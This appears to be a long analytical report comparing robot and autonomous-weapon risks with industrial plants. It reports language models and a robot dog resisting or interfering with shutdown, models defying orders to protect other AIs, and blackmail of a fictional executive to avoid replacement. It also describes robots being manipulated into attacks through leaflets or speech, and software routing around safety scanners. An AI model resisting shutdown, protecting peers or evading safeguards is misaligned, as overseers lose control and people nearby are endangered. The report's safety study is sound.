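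A group of robot hackers linked to the DEF CON conference published a database of such flaws in December 2026. An attacker could exploit 167 of the 255 flaws specific to robots (65%) over a network without logging in or needing the user to do anything. Only 127 (50%) had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software. The group judged that 81 (32%) could seriously endanger people. These are shares of known flaws rather than of robots, and they depend on which machines researchers chose to examine. Some makers may also have fixed flaws without announcing it. None of the disclosures in the table describes an injury.

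### Manipulation through language

An attacker can turn some robots against people without breaking in. A robot that runs on a vision-language model may treat words it merely sees or hears as instructions.

iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes a demonstration at a Taiwanese security conference in 2026. The security company VicOne had trained a robot dog to make a heart gesture at a picture of a smiling woman and to take a fighting stance at a picture of a boxer. When a researcher put a leaflet with combat-related words in front of the woman's picture, the dog threw a punch instead. In August, presenters at the Black Hat conference in the United States got a Unitree robot dog to attack a person just by talking to it, according to Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*.

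These demonstrations show that such manipulation is possible, but not how often it would work. VicOne sells protection for robots, and it had itself trained the dog, including in the fighting stance. A commercial delivery robot might have no such movement to trigger. But a robot that can carry out almost any spoken request can presumably carry out harmful ones too, and its maker can't list every sentence that might lead to them.

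Limits on a robot's speed and force still help protect people from a punch, because they can apply no matter who gives the command. They don't help if somebody has manipulated a kitchen robot into pouring bleach into a cup, because pouring takes little speed or force.

### Plants and robots compared

| | Plant | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Access by strangers | Fences, guards and often separate networks | Often within reach, by radio or through the maker's cloud service |
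| Mobility after takeover | None, though gas can spread | Can approach people and other robots |
| Identical units | Few, each with its own layout | Thousands or millions |
| Harm per unit | Up to thousands of deaths | Usually one or a few |

Strangers can get access to a robot more easily than to a plant. Engineers designed plant control systems on the understanding that they would not be connected to the outside world (Blowers, Iribarne and colleagues, 2016, *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems*). Home devices are cheap, mass-produced and usually online, and their software is often insecure. Plants are losing their isolation as their owners connect them for convenience. But an attacker can also buy a robot and practise on it at home, as the researcher who examined the Shark machines did with two of his own, and can't do the same with a refinery. The Triton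 group spent about four months inside the plant's systems, and its malware worked only on one controller model with particular software versions.

A hijacked robot can also go to its victims. Staff can evacuate a plant because they know where the danger is, but people in a shopping centre may not know which robot to run from. Unplugging a battery-powered robot doesn't stop it. If the attacker has locked out the operator, as the flaws in the Vision 60 would allow, somebody may have to stop the robot by hand.

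The number of identical units matters because someone who finds a flaw in one can use it against all of them. The researcher who examined the Shark vacuum cleaners saw about 674,000 machines in one region send a reply linked to the vulnerable function, though he did not take them over. A vacuum cleaner can spy on its owner but can hardly kill anyone. So far, the largest fleets with known flaws have mostly been physically harmless, and humanoids strong enough to hurt people are still few.

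A single plant is still far more dangerous than a single robot, as Bhopal showed, but accident figures understate the harm a robot could do under an attacker's control. A lorry crash rarely kills more than a few people, but in Nice in 2016 a man killed 86 by deliberately driving a lorry through a crowd. The earlier example assumed that one humanoid in 1,000 killed somebody, so it took four million to match Bhopal's official death toll. If an attacker steered them at people and one in 50 killed somebody, 200,000 would be enough. Both rates are guesses, but the rate for an attack should be higher because the harm is deliberate.

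A single robot is usually easier to turn against people than a plant, but a plant is the better target for someone who wants to kill thousands. That would change if millions of strong robots shared a flaw that one person could exploit remotely.

### Which plant practices carry over

The FBI recommends keeping safety systems on isolated networks. A robot's designers can do something similar by wiring the controller that limits its movements separately from the computer that handles Wi-Fi and speech. According to Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues, many robots have separate internal and external networks, but the internal one often lacks even a simple check on who is using it. The whole robot is harder to isolate because a fleet needs updates and sometimes remote help. Piacente reports advice to keep humanoid robots away from critical networks, which protects those networks but not people near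 the robot.

Langner is scathing about relying on isolation, antivirus software and security patches, because he thinks these defenses don't address how Stuxnet worked. The attack on Natanz supports his view of isolation, since it got in without an outside connection. But isolation still makes an attack slower and more expensive, so his point is better taken as a reason to use other barriers as well.

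Hard-wired limits are one such barrier. A circuit that cuts the motor's power above a certain speed works even if an attacker controls all the software, as long as the circuit has its own sensor. If it relies on readings that pass through the main computer, the attacker can falsify them, as at Natanz. The limit must also be low enough to protect people. The 100-kilogram arm from the earlier example could be limited to about 0.33 metres a second, but a driverless car that slow would be useless. A humanoid needs quick, powerful movements to keep its balance, so its limits can't be very strict either.

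Signed updates also carry over to robots. The maker attaches a digital signature to each update, and the robot rejects any software without a valid one. This stops a stranger from installing altered software, but not an attacker who gets into the maker's systems and alters an update before the maker signs it. The Department of Justice alleges that Russian intelligence officers hid malware called Havex in legitimate updates for industrial control systems, and infected more than 17,000 devices through this and other methods. Releasing an update to a few robots first may not help, because an attacker can program the harmful behaviour to start only after every robot has the update.

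Other plant practices depend on controlling who enters the site. The FBI advises plants to lock controllers in cabinets, audit the physical keys and keep unauthorised people away from the equipment. A hospital could do some of this at a charging station, but a robot in a shop works among strangers all day, and anyone within Bluetooth range has, in effect, the same access as someone inside a plant's fence.

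One advantage of robots is that their makers can quickly repair a whole fleet through the same central connection that an attacker might exploit. Owners of Shark robots did not have to install anything, whereas the FBI found older controllers vulnerable to the Triton malware still in use almost four years after Schneider Electric released a fix.

The EU's Machinery Regulation will treat such attacks as a matter of machine safety from 20 January 2027. HeadTopics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化…RoboNext2026* reports that it will require control systems not to cause a dangerous situation even when somebody maliciously interferes with them.

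### The cause test for attacks

Other machines already share the risk of being taken over through a network. The Stuxnet and Triton malware turned industrial controllers, including safety systems, against the plants they served. Mobile machines can be taken over too. In 2015 two researchers remotely took control of a Jeep on an American highway, and its maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The Jeep was mass-produced and connected, and it had a human driver.

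Manipulation through language is the best candidate for a new cause, but on the strict test it isn't new. Although no one can talk a pressure valve into opening, fraudsters have always talked guards into opening doors, and for decades hackers have typed commands into web forms meant for names and addresses. The remedy does differ. Programmers stopped the attacks on web forms by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model receives both in the same stream of words and pictures, and nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate them. Until somebody does, designers can't count on a robot to ignore a harmful instruction, and need limits that hold whatever anyone says to it.

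## How do autonomous weapons compare with other weapons?

Limits on speed and force protect people from most robots, whatever commands the robots receive. A weapon has to be able to kill, so it can be safe only in the narrower sense that it harms nobody except the people its user intends to harm, and harms them only when the user intends it to.

### What makes a weapon safe

A weapon can go off when it shouldn't, as when a shell explodes in its crate, or it can hit the wrong target. MIL-STD-882, the US military's standard for system safety, defines an accident as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage, so harm to the intended target doesn't count as an accident.

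Engineers have become good at preventing weapons from going off by accident. In an artillery shell, the fuze that sets off the explosive has two locks, and both must open before it can work. Each lock responds to a different physical condition, usually the violent push of the launch for one and the fast spin from the grooves in the barrel for the other. Falling off a lorry jolts a shell but doesn't spin it. If each lock wrongly opened in one such accident out of 1,000, independently of the other, both would open in one out of a million.

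Nuclear weapons are designed to an "always/never" rule, which says that a weapon must always explode when the proper authority orders it and never otherwise. In 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming steps as it fell, and a government safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. Since 1968, the American requirement has been that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion must be below one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal handling, and below one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. Later bombs have "strong links", which let the firing signal through only after receiving a unique pattern, and "weak links", which fail early in a fire so that the bomb cannot detonate. The "always" and "never" requirements conflict, because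 any lock that prevents an accidental explosion might also jam when somebody gives a real order.

In a review under MIL-STD-882, engineers list a weapon's hazards, grade each by severity and probability, and reduce the worst ones, trying remedies in much the same order as designers of factory machines. A programme manager may accept a small remaining risk, but only a much more senior official may accept a large one. The engineers also grade software by how much control it has. Software that could kill somebody before anyone can step in gets the most thorough analysis and testing.

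These safeguards work better against accidental firing than against wrong targets. A fuze can detect that a shell has been fired, but not whether it is about to hit a barracks or a school. The gunner chooses the shell's target, whereas engineers must build target selection into an autonomous weapon.

### Landmines

An anti-personnel mine needs neither an operator nor a computer to explode. Somebody buries it, arms it and leaves, and it goes off when anything heavy enough presses on it. Mines and other abandoned explosives still kill or injure more than 5,000 people a year, most of them civilians, and some of the mines are decades old.

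A pressure mine isn't a robot by the definition used here, because it computes nothing. But it comes close to the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator." Whether a pressure plate "selects" anything is debatable, and the Pentagon excludes mines from its policy on autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of such weapons.

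Diplomats have found ways to limit mines without making them better at choosing targets. A 1996 protocol to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) requires at least 90% of mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. Engineers could put similar limits on an autonomous weapon without needing it to recognise civilians, for example by making it shut down after an hour or outside a marked area.

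### Target selection by software

Weapons have selected targets for decades. The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, which entered service in 1979, waited underwater, listened for the sound of a submarine and released a homing torpedo.

A buried mine endangers only people who come to it. A drone that searches for targets within 10 kilometres covers about 314 square kilometres, an area nobody can fence off. But the drone also has advantages. An anti-tank mine will explode under a bus, while a drone with software that recognises tanks may not attack it. The drone's battery lasts for hours, whereas a mine can lie in a field for 50 years.

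How often an autonomous weapon picks the wrong target depends heavily on where its user sends it. Suppose its software recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks. In an area with 20 tanks and 2,000 other vehicles, it picks out 19 tanks and 20 other vehicles, so more than half its targets are wrong. In a desert with 20 tanks and 100 other vehicles, it also picks out 19 tanks, but only one other vehicle.

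AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports the Red Cross's view that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable, and contrasts them with a bullet, whose path is predictable. The contrast is fair, because someone who launches a drone that searches for its target may not know which vehicle it will strike, or where. But mines are also unpredictable, since the person who lays one doesn't know who will step on it.

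### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system classified aircraft automatically and could also automate the firing sequence, but people made the decision to fire. They had about four minutes to decide after the airliner appeared on their radar. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them, though the Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly shown it climbing. The official inquiries mainly blamed human error under stress, including "scenario fulfillment", in which a crew that expects an attack ignores or misreads evidence against one.

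*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study in the Texas National Security Review, traces the mistake to the 1970s. The Aegis display showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so the crew had to compare readings from different times in their heads or on scratch pads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer, RCA, who had served on ships with similar systems in the Vietnam War, had pressed unsuccessfully for an indicator of climb and descent. Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have got the readings of a descending aircraft. The 153-page official report refers to the captain more than 70 times but never to RCA.

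In the Iraq War of 2003, the automation in the Patriot, an American air-defence system, was itself wrong. On 23 March, a Patriot shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew of two. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the Patriot battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot. These were three of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war.

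Tests had already shown that the Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, but nobody had corrected this or included it in the operators' training. The F/A-18C's case involved the false track of a ballistic missile, which several Patriot radars could produce when they were close together and tracking the same aircraft. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's system for telling friend from foe performed poorly. Exercises had revealed the problem before the war, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It recommended giving operators more control over firing.

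More human control would not have been enough on its own. The British inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide and little information with which to overrule the computer. The crew of the Vincennes had full control and misread correct information from their computer.

### Complexity or bad purchasing?

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, cites the Patriot losses as normal accidents in Perrow's sense, the kind that complex, tightly coupled systems will eventually have. Ding accepts that complexity played a part, especially in the false missile track. But the trouble telling friend from foe was foreseeable. Pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

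Ding instead blames how the military buys software. Under the usual "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements, a contractor writes the software, and its users try it only near the end, when changing the design is too expensive. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the Aegis requirements in one meeting of a few hours.

An earlier Patriot failure fits this explanation well. In 1991 a Patriot at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. A rounding error had made the system's clock drift by about a third of a second over 100 hours of continuous running. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the Patriot looked for it in the wrong place. Engineers had already written a correction but hadn't treated it as urgent. They didn't expect anyone to run the system for so long without restarting it, though they might have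 learned otherwise by asking a few operators.

Ding contrasts these cases with the software that planned flights during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. Its developers, an Air Force unit called Kessel Run, regularly revised it with its users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, they fixed it within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission, and that a failure would not have had the same consequences as one in a weapon. Another weakness in the comparison is that most American military software came from the waterfall method, presumably including many systems that never caused a fatal accident. The cases make a good argument that the method contributed to these accidents, but they can't show how much safer the alternative would have been.

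### Thirty wrong shots or one

Scharre's main argument about autonomous weapons, which he set out in a 2016 report and later in his book *Army of None*, is that autonomy changes how much damage a mistake does before a person intervenes. The argument doesn't depend on how often the weapons make mistakes. Somebody who has to approve every shot may notice the first wrong one and stop, but an autonomous weapon can repeat the mistake until somebody regains control or it runs out of ammunition.

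Suppose an air-defence system starts to misidentify friendly aircraft and fires every 10 seconds. If its supervisors take five minutes to stop it, it fires on friendly aircraft 30 times. A system that needs approval for each shot might do so only once.

The "one" depends on the approver. Suppose they approve each wrong target with probability *p*, and shut the system down as soon as they refuse one. The average number of wrong engagements over 30 attempts is then p + p² + … + p³⁰:

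| Chance of approving a wrong target | Average number of wrong engagements |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 26 |
| 100% | 30 |

An approver who trusts the machine almost completely adds little protection. The calculation also assumes that each decision is a fresh chance to notice the mistake, but someone who believed a misleading screen the first time will probably believe it the second time. News of an earlier mistake doesn't always prevent another, since the F/A-18C's pilot died more than a week after the Tornado's crew.

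The figure of thirty is right only if every shot is wrong, which is plausible if the software has a systematic fault but not if it makes occasional random errors. If only one identification in 50 was wrong, 30 shots would include 0.6 mistakes on average. A launcher with eight missiles can't fire more than eight wrong shots. The number could also be higher, because five minutes is optimistic if the enemy is jamming the radio, and 100 launchers with the same fault could fire 800 missiles between them.

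Approval also takes time, which an air defence may not have. If 30 real missiles arrive in five minutes and each approval takes 20 seconds, the crew can engage only 15. A designer might compromise by letting the system fire three times before it needs a person's confirmation. That would cap the mistakes at three per launcher, though it would delay the fourth shot in a real attack.

These objections weaken Scharre's argument but don't refute it. Approval limits the damage only if the approver is willing to refuse and has the time and information to do so.

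### For and against autonomous weapons

*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report funded by the US Navy, sets out the case for these weapons. Robots don't get tired, frightened or angry. They wouldn't kill civilians to avenge a dead friend, and they might report soldiers who did. They would also keep some soldiers out of danger. Lin and colleagues ask only that robots break the laws of war less often than people do, a standard they consider low but important.

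The Vincennes gives this some support, since stress probably contributed to the crew's mistake. But software can't refuse an order because it looks wrong, as the Soviet officer did in effect when he dismissed the false missile warning in 1983. (Nor was the Patriot angry with the Tornado.)

An autonomous weapon that makes mistakes less often than a soldier may not do less harm, because each mistake can be repeated until someone stops it. Suppose the weapon begins making mistakes one-fifth as often as a soldier, but makes 30 wrong engagements each time, while the soldier makes one. It would then do six times as much harm. If it were limited to three wrong engagements each time, it would do 40% less. The comparison therefore depends on how often mistakes start and how long they continue, and nobody has good figures for either. According to AP, activists say that armed drones have already struck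 targets independently in a few places, but not on a wide scale.

Lin and colleagues also list objections that would remain even if the weapons were accurate. An enemy could capture or hack them. Governments might go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers would die. It may also be unclear who is responsible for an unlawful killing, which is partly a question about the law of robots in general.

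### American policy

The US Department of Defense first issued its rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The current edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is meant partly to reduce both the probability and the consequences of failures. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented this edition, told reporters that it prohibits no particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't specify which levels are appropriate.

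According to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt. One exemption covers supervised defences against attacks that come too fast for people to approve each shot.

The rules are changing. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. In April it had also revised its guidance on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a report by Bloomberg journalists who saw the unpublished text. The guidance describes future systems in which AI starts an action while people monitor it, and raises the possibility that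 the speed of war will require complete autonomy. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always involved in critical decisions.

How much that assurance is worth depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon, and Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on this. The same weapon may also work in more than one way. The Patriot has automatic operating modes, according to Ding, so a change of orders could remove the difference between one wrong shot and thirty for a weapon like that, without any change to the machine. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the definition cover targeting software as well as the drone or missile that carries out the strike. The Vincennes is a good argument for this, because the display that confused its crew did not itself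 fire anything.

ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order on counter-drone weapons that bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This is sensible for a gun whose mechanism stays the same. But if a weapon uses machine learning, somebody has to decide whether retraining it is a material change, and the effects of retraining are hard to predict.

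In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of more than 300 military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but monitoring matters a lot if the main danger is a mistake that continues until somebody notices it.

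The Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomous weapons. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported the announcement of an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Two months later the Pentagon was still setting it up, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### The UN talks

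In November 2026 the members of the CCW, the convention that limits scattered mines, met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block an agreement. A proposal by seven countries to start negotiating rules failed.

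The members agreed to spend two years developing an "instrument". News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) explains that a group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The organization wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and restrictions on all others.

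Reuters adds that some observers want states to consider negotiating outside the convention. When CCW members failed to agree on a ban on anti-personnel mines in 1996, supporters of a ban negotiated a separate treaty and signed it the following year. More than 150 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A treaty on autonomous weapons might also lack the largest producers of those weapons, though the mine ban probably discouraged some countries that didn't join from using mines.

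### The harm and cause tests

Autonomous weapons do the same kind of harm as other weapons. They kill with the same explosives and bullets, and a nuclear bomb can kill far more people at once than any existing drone fleet. Thirty mistaken attacks instead of one is a difference in degree. In the future, a few people might order a fleet to pick out and kill thousands, but massacres have also killed large numbers of chosen people. The fleet would need fewer people willing to kill, which might make such a massacre easier to start.

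The causes have precedents too. Landmines kill without an operator, the CAPTOR mine selected its own targets, and the Patriot missile system misclassified aircraft. The 2012 directive lists human error, coding errors, malfunctions, poor communications and cyberattacks among the possible causes of failure, and all of these occur in other machines.

An autonomous weapon with a learned component has the same difficulty as a Waymo car, because nobody can write down what a surrendering soldier looks like any more than what a pedestrian looks like. An enemy will also try to fool the weapon's software, which other road users rarely do to a car's. By the strict test, even deception is not a new cause, because soldiers have always used camouflage and decoys. But there are fewer ways to handle uncertainty in a weapon. A car can slow down and look again if it can't identify something ahead, while a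 Patriot battery has about a minute to tell an aircraft from a missile, and somebody may die whether it fires or not.

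## Can a robot work against its own safeguards?

An enemy who sets out decoys wants the weapon to fail, but a robot might get past a safeguard without anyone wanting it to, because the safeguard gets in the way of its task. The strongest argument that robots are dangerous in a new way rests on this possibility.

### The argument from goal pursuit

Some robots run software that compares possible actions and picks the one it predicts will score best on some measure of success. Such a robot pursues a goal only in this limited sense, without wishes or malice. If a safeguard lowers the score, the software will favour actions that avoid the safeguard, whereas a chemical escapes only if its valve is open or broken. More capable software compares more actions and predicts their results better, so it is more likely to find a way round the safeguard. Engineers rate barriers by how often they fail at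 random, so according to the argument the ratings don't hold for a robot whose software looks for actions that get past them.

Suppose a hospital's delivery robot learns its routes by trial and error and scores a point for each tray that arrives on time. A laser scanner stops the robot whenever somebody is close, which delays it. On one route, a row of parked beds hides people from the scanner, so the robot rarely stops and delivers more trays on time. The training therefore favours the route where the robot is most likely to hit somebody, even if the software has no information about the scanner.

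If the scanner fails to protect people on one route in 1,000, a robot that picked a route at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking an unprotected one. A robot that compares *n* unrelated routes has a chance of 1 − 0.999ⁿ of finding at least one:

| Routes compared | Chance that at least one is unprotected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

A second, independent barrier of the same quality would help, since only one route in a million would then get past both. But software that compared a million routes would again have a 63% chance of finding one that did. The calculation overstates the danger in one respect, because the robot would take an unprotected route only if it also scored better than the others, and many gaps in a barrier are of no use to the robot.

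### A pothole and a chess robot

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) addressed a simpler problem, that a machine can cause harm by obeying orders. In one of their examples, a construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

They proposed two kinds of constraint. "Dont-disturb" forbids any action that would make a given condition false, even if the robot has to refuse an order. "Restore" lets the robot make the condition false while it works but requires it to make it true again afterwards, unless this conflicts with the order. The choice between them can affect safety. If a robot lowers the rail of a hospital bed to reach a table, "restore" would let it leave the rail down until it had finished, and the patient might fall out in the meantime.

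The planning software checks each action against these constraints before adding it to a plan. A program told to free up disk space, for example, might delete a file only after copying it to tape. The software therefore searches for plans that keep the safeguard, because a plan that breaks the constraint doesn't count as a solution. But a plan might satisfy the wording of a constraint without serving its purpose, as when the file is copied to a tape that nobody can read. Weld and Etzioni also assumed that the robot has complete and correct information and that nothing else changes its surroundings, and they listed both assumptions among the problems still to solve.

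Their construction robot would presumably stop if somebody switched it off. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that more advanced machines would resist. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win games while it is off, so actions that prevent a shutdown score better than actions that allow one. He expected the same of almost any goal. He called such tendencies drives and wrote in the abstract that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves open the possibility that engineers could counteract them.

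In a talk about the paper, Omohundro was less hopeful. He said that if a system could score better by rewriting its own program, it would treat any barrier to this as a problem to solve. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) applies the argument to roboticists who tell nervous onlookers "We can always unplug it!"

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) objects that a chess program can't do any of this. The program searches only among the options its designers gave it, which are chess moves, and no chess move can stop someone from unplugging it. This is a good objection for chess programs and many robots. If the delivery robot's software can only choose routes and speeds, it will never rewrite the scanner's program, though it may still find the row of beds. The objection is much weaker for a robot that can carry out almost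 any spoken instruction or write its own code.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a different objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). He argues that a robot might prefer carrying on to stopping, but still prefer obeying a request to stop over ignoring it. Similarly, his dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Omohundro's argument doesn't rule out such a robot, because a robot can have several goals, and respecting people's wishes may be one of them.

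Thorstad is mainly answering the claim that AI could wipe out humanity, and he doesn't expect critics of that claim to deny that some systems will sometimes resist a shutdown. A robot could injure somebody with much less resistance than it would take to wipe out humanity. A robot arm moving at 2 metres a second, for example, travels another 2 metres if it stops one second late.

### The off-switch game

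Omohundro's chess robot has a fixed goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to benefit a person but is unsure what would benefit them. It can take an action without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always knows whether the action is good, they will block it when it is bad, so waiting for their decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and the robot does best by leaving its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in their model, a robot never gains by disabling the switch if the person always decides correctly.

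If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *p*, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *p* and a bad one with probability *p*. Waiting is then worth 6 × (1 − *p*) − 4 × *p* = 6 − 10*p*. If *p* is above 0.4, this is less than the 2 that acting at once is worth, so the robot does better by not waiting. The robot's own guess that the action is good is wrong 40% of the time, so in this example it defers only to somebody it expects to be wrong less often than that.

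A more confident robot therefore demands a more reliable person. With somebody who is wrong 5% of the time, the values are:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 | Wait |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 | Wait |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | Act |

The confidence in the first column is the robot's own estimate. Learned components can be very confident and wrong, so a robot that was right only 60% of the time but estimated 99% would override a person who was right 95% of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, for several kinds of human error, a robot must be uncertain to leave its off switch alone. Uncertainty isn't always enough, as the case of p above 0.4 shows. Too much of it also makes a robot useless, according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017). For example,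 a delivery robot that asked permission at every door would deliver meals too late.

A robot is sometimes right to override a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

The model rests on several assumptions that favour deference. The robot's payoff is the person's benefit, and the person's decision gives it information about that benefit. The robot makes a single decision and has no other source of information. If it had another source, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, it might do better to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. A robot that earns points for delivering trays doesn't fit the model. If a delivery earns 10 points whatever happens to the patients, acting is worth 10, and waiting is worth less whenever somebody might press the switch.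 So the game shows what designers should aim for, but it doesn't show that the robots they build will defer.

### Tests on software

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models without robot bodies interfere with attempts to shut them down. Thorstad summarises the most thorough test, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI. Thirteen models solved maths problems until a message warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over everything else.

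*I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a study of seven models by researchers at two Californian universities, in which models defied instructions in order to protect other AI systems from being shut down. In one scenario, a fictional company told Google's Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would have shut down another AI system.

The shutdown tests may show confused instructions and not a goal of survival. A team at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, report. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately took the step that would shut it down:

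| Instruction about the shutdown | Compliant runs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Allow it | 84% |
| Allow it, because it takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |

The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and another OpenAI model. In 89% of Gemini's failures under the second instruction, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

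Not all readers of the DeepMind post were persuaded. One compared the test to a maths quiz where candidates are told to let anyone take their pen, and thought it would still be odd to hide the pen. The DeepMind team replied that an escape room is a better comparison, because players expect surprising announcements to be part of the game. Another reader argued that the models do work out that staying on helps them finish the task, and that clear instructions merely outweigh this for now. Readers also cited an Anthropic experiment in which most models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced, even when they had no set goal and the replacement had the same aims.

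The DeepMind explanation seems right for this test, since a strong drive to survive should not vanish when somebody rewords a sentence. But it is less reassuring for a robot, which can hit somebody even if it has only misunderstood its instructions. A thousand compliant runs are also weak evidence by the standards of machine safety. By the formula used earlier for failure-free testing, they show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. At just under that rate, a robot that people tried to stop ten times a day could still ignore them about 11 times a year.

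### A robot dog and its red button

Palisade Research also tested a physical robot in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*. A language model controlled a robot dog that patrolled a room containing a large red button marked "DOG SHUTDOWN". When the model saw somebody press the button, it interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and in 52 of 100 simulated ones. Telling the model to allow the shutdown made interference less common in simulation but did not eliminate it. With only ten trials, the true rate on the real robot could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

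The button took effect only on the dog's next action, and the model could change the button's software. A button that cut the battery cable would have worked whatever the model did to the software. In this respect a robot is easier to stop than a software agent. The agent might have copied itself to another server, but a copy of the dog's software can't move the dog's legs without power.

A hard-wired power cut doesn't depend on the robot's choices, but somebody still has to press the button. In *The shutdown problem*, Elliott Thornley lists blocking people's access to the power source as one way a machine might prevent a shutdown. The delivery robot could do something similar without touching its switch if it learned that it scored better on routes away from the nurses who tended to stop it. An arm holding a cutting tool might be able to reach its own cable. To deal with these cases, designers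 can use a remote button that cuts the power through a separate circuit and put the cable out of the arm's reach.

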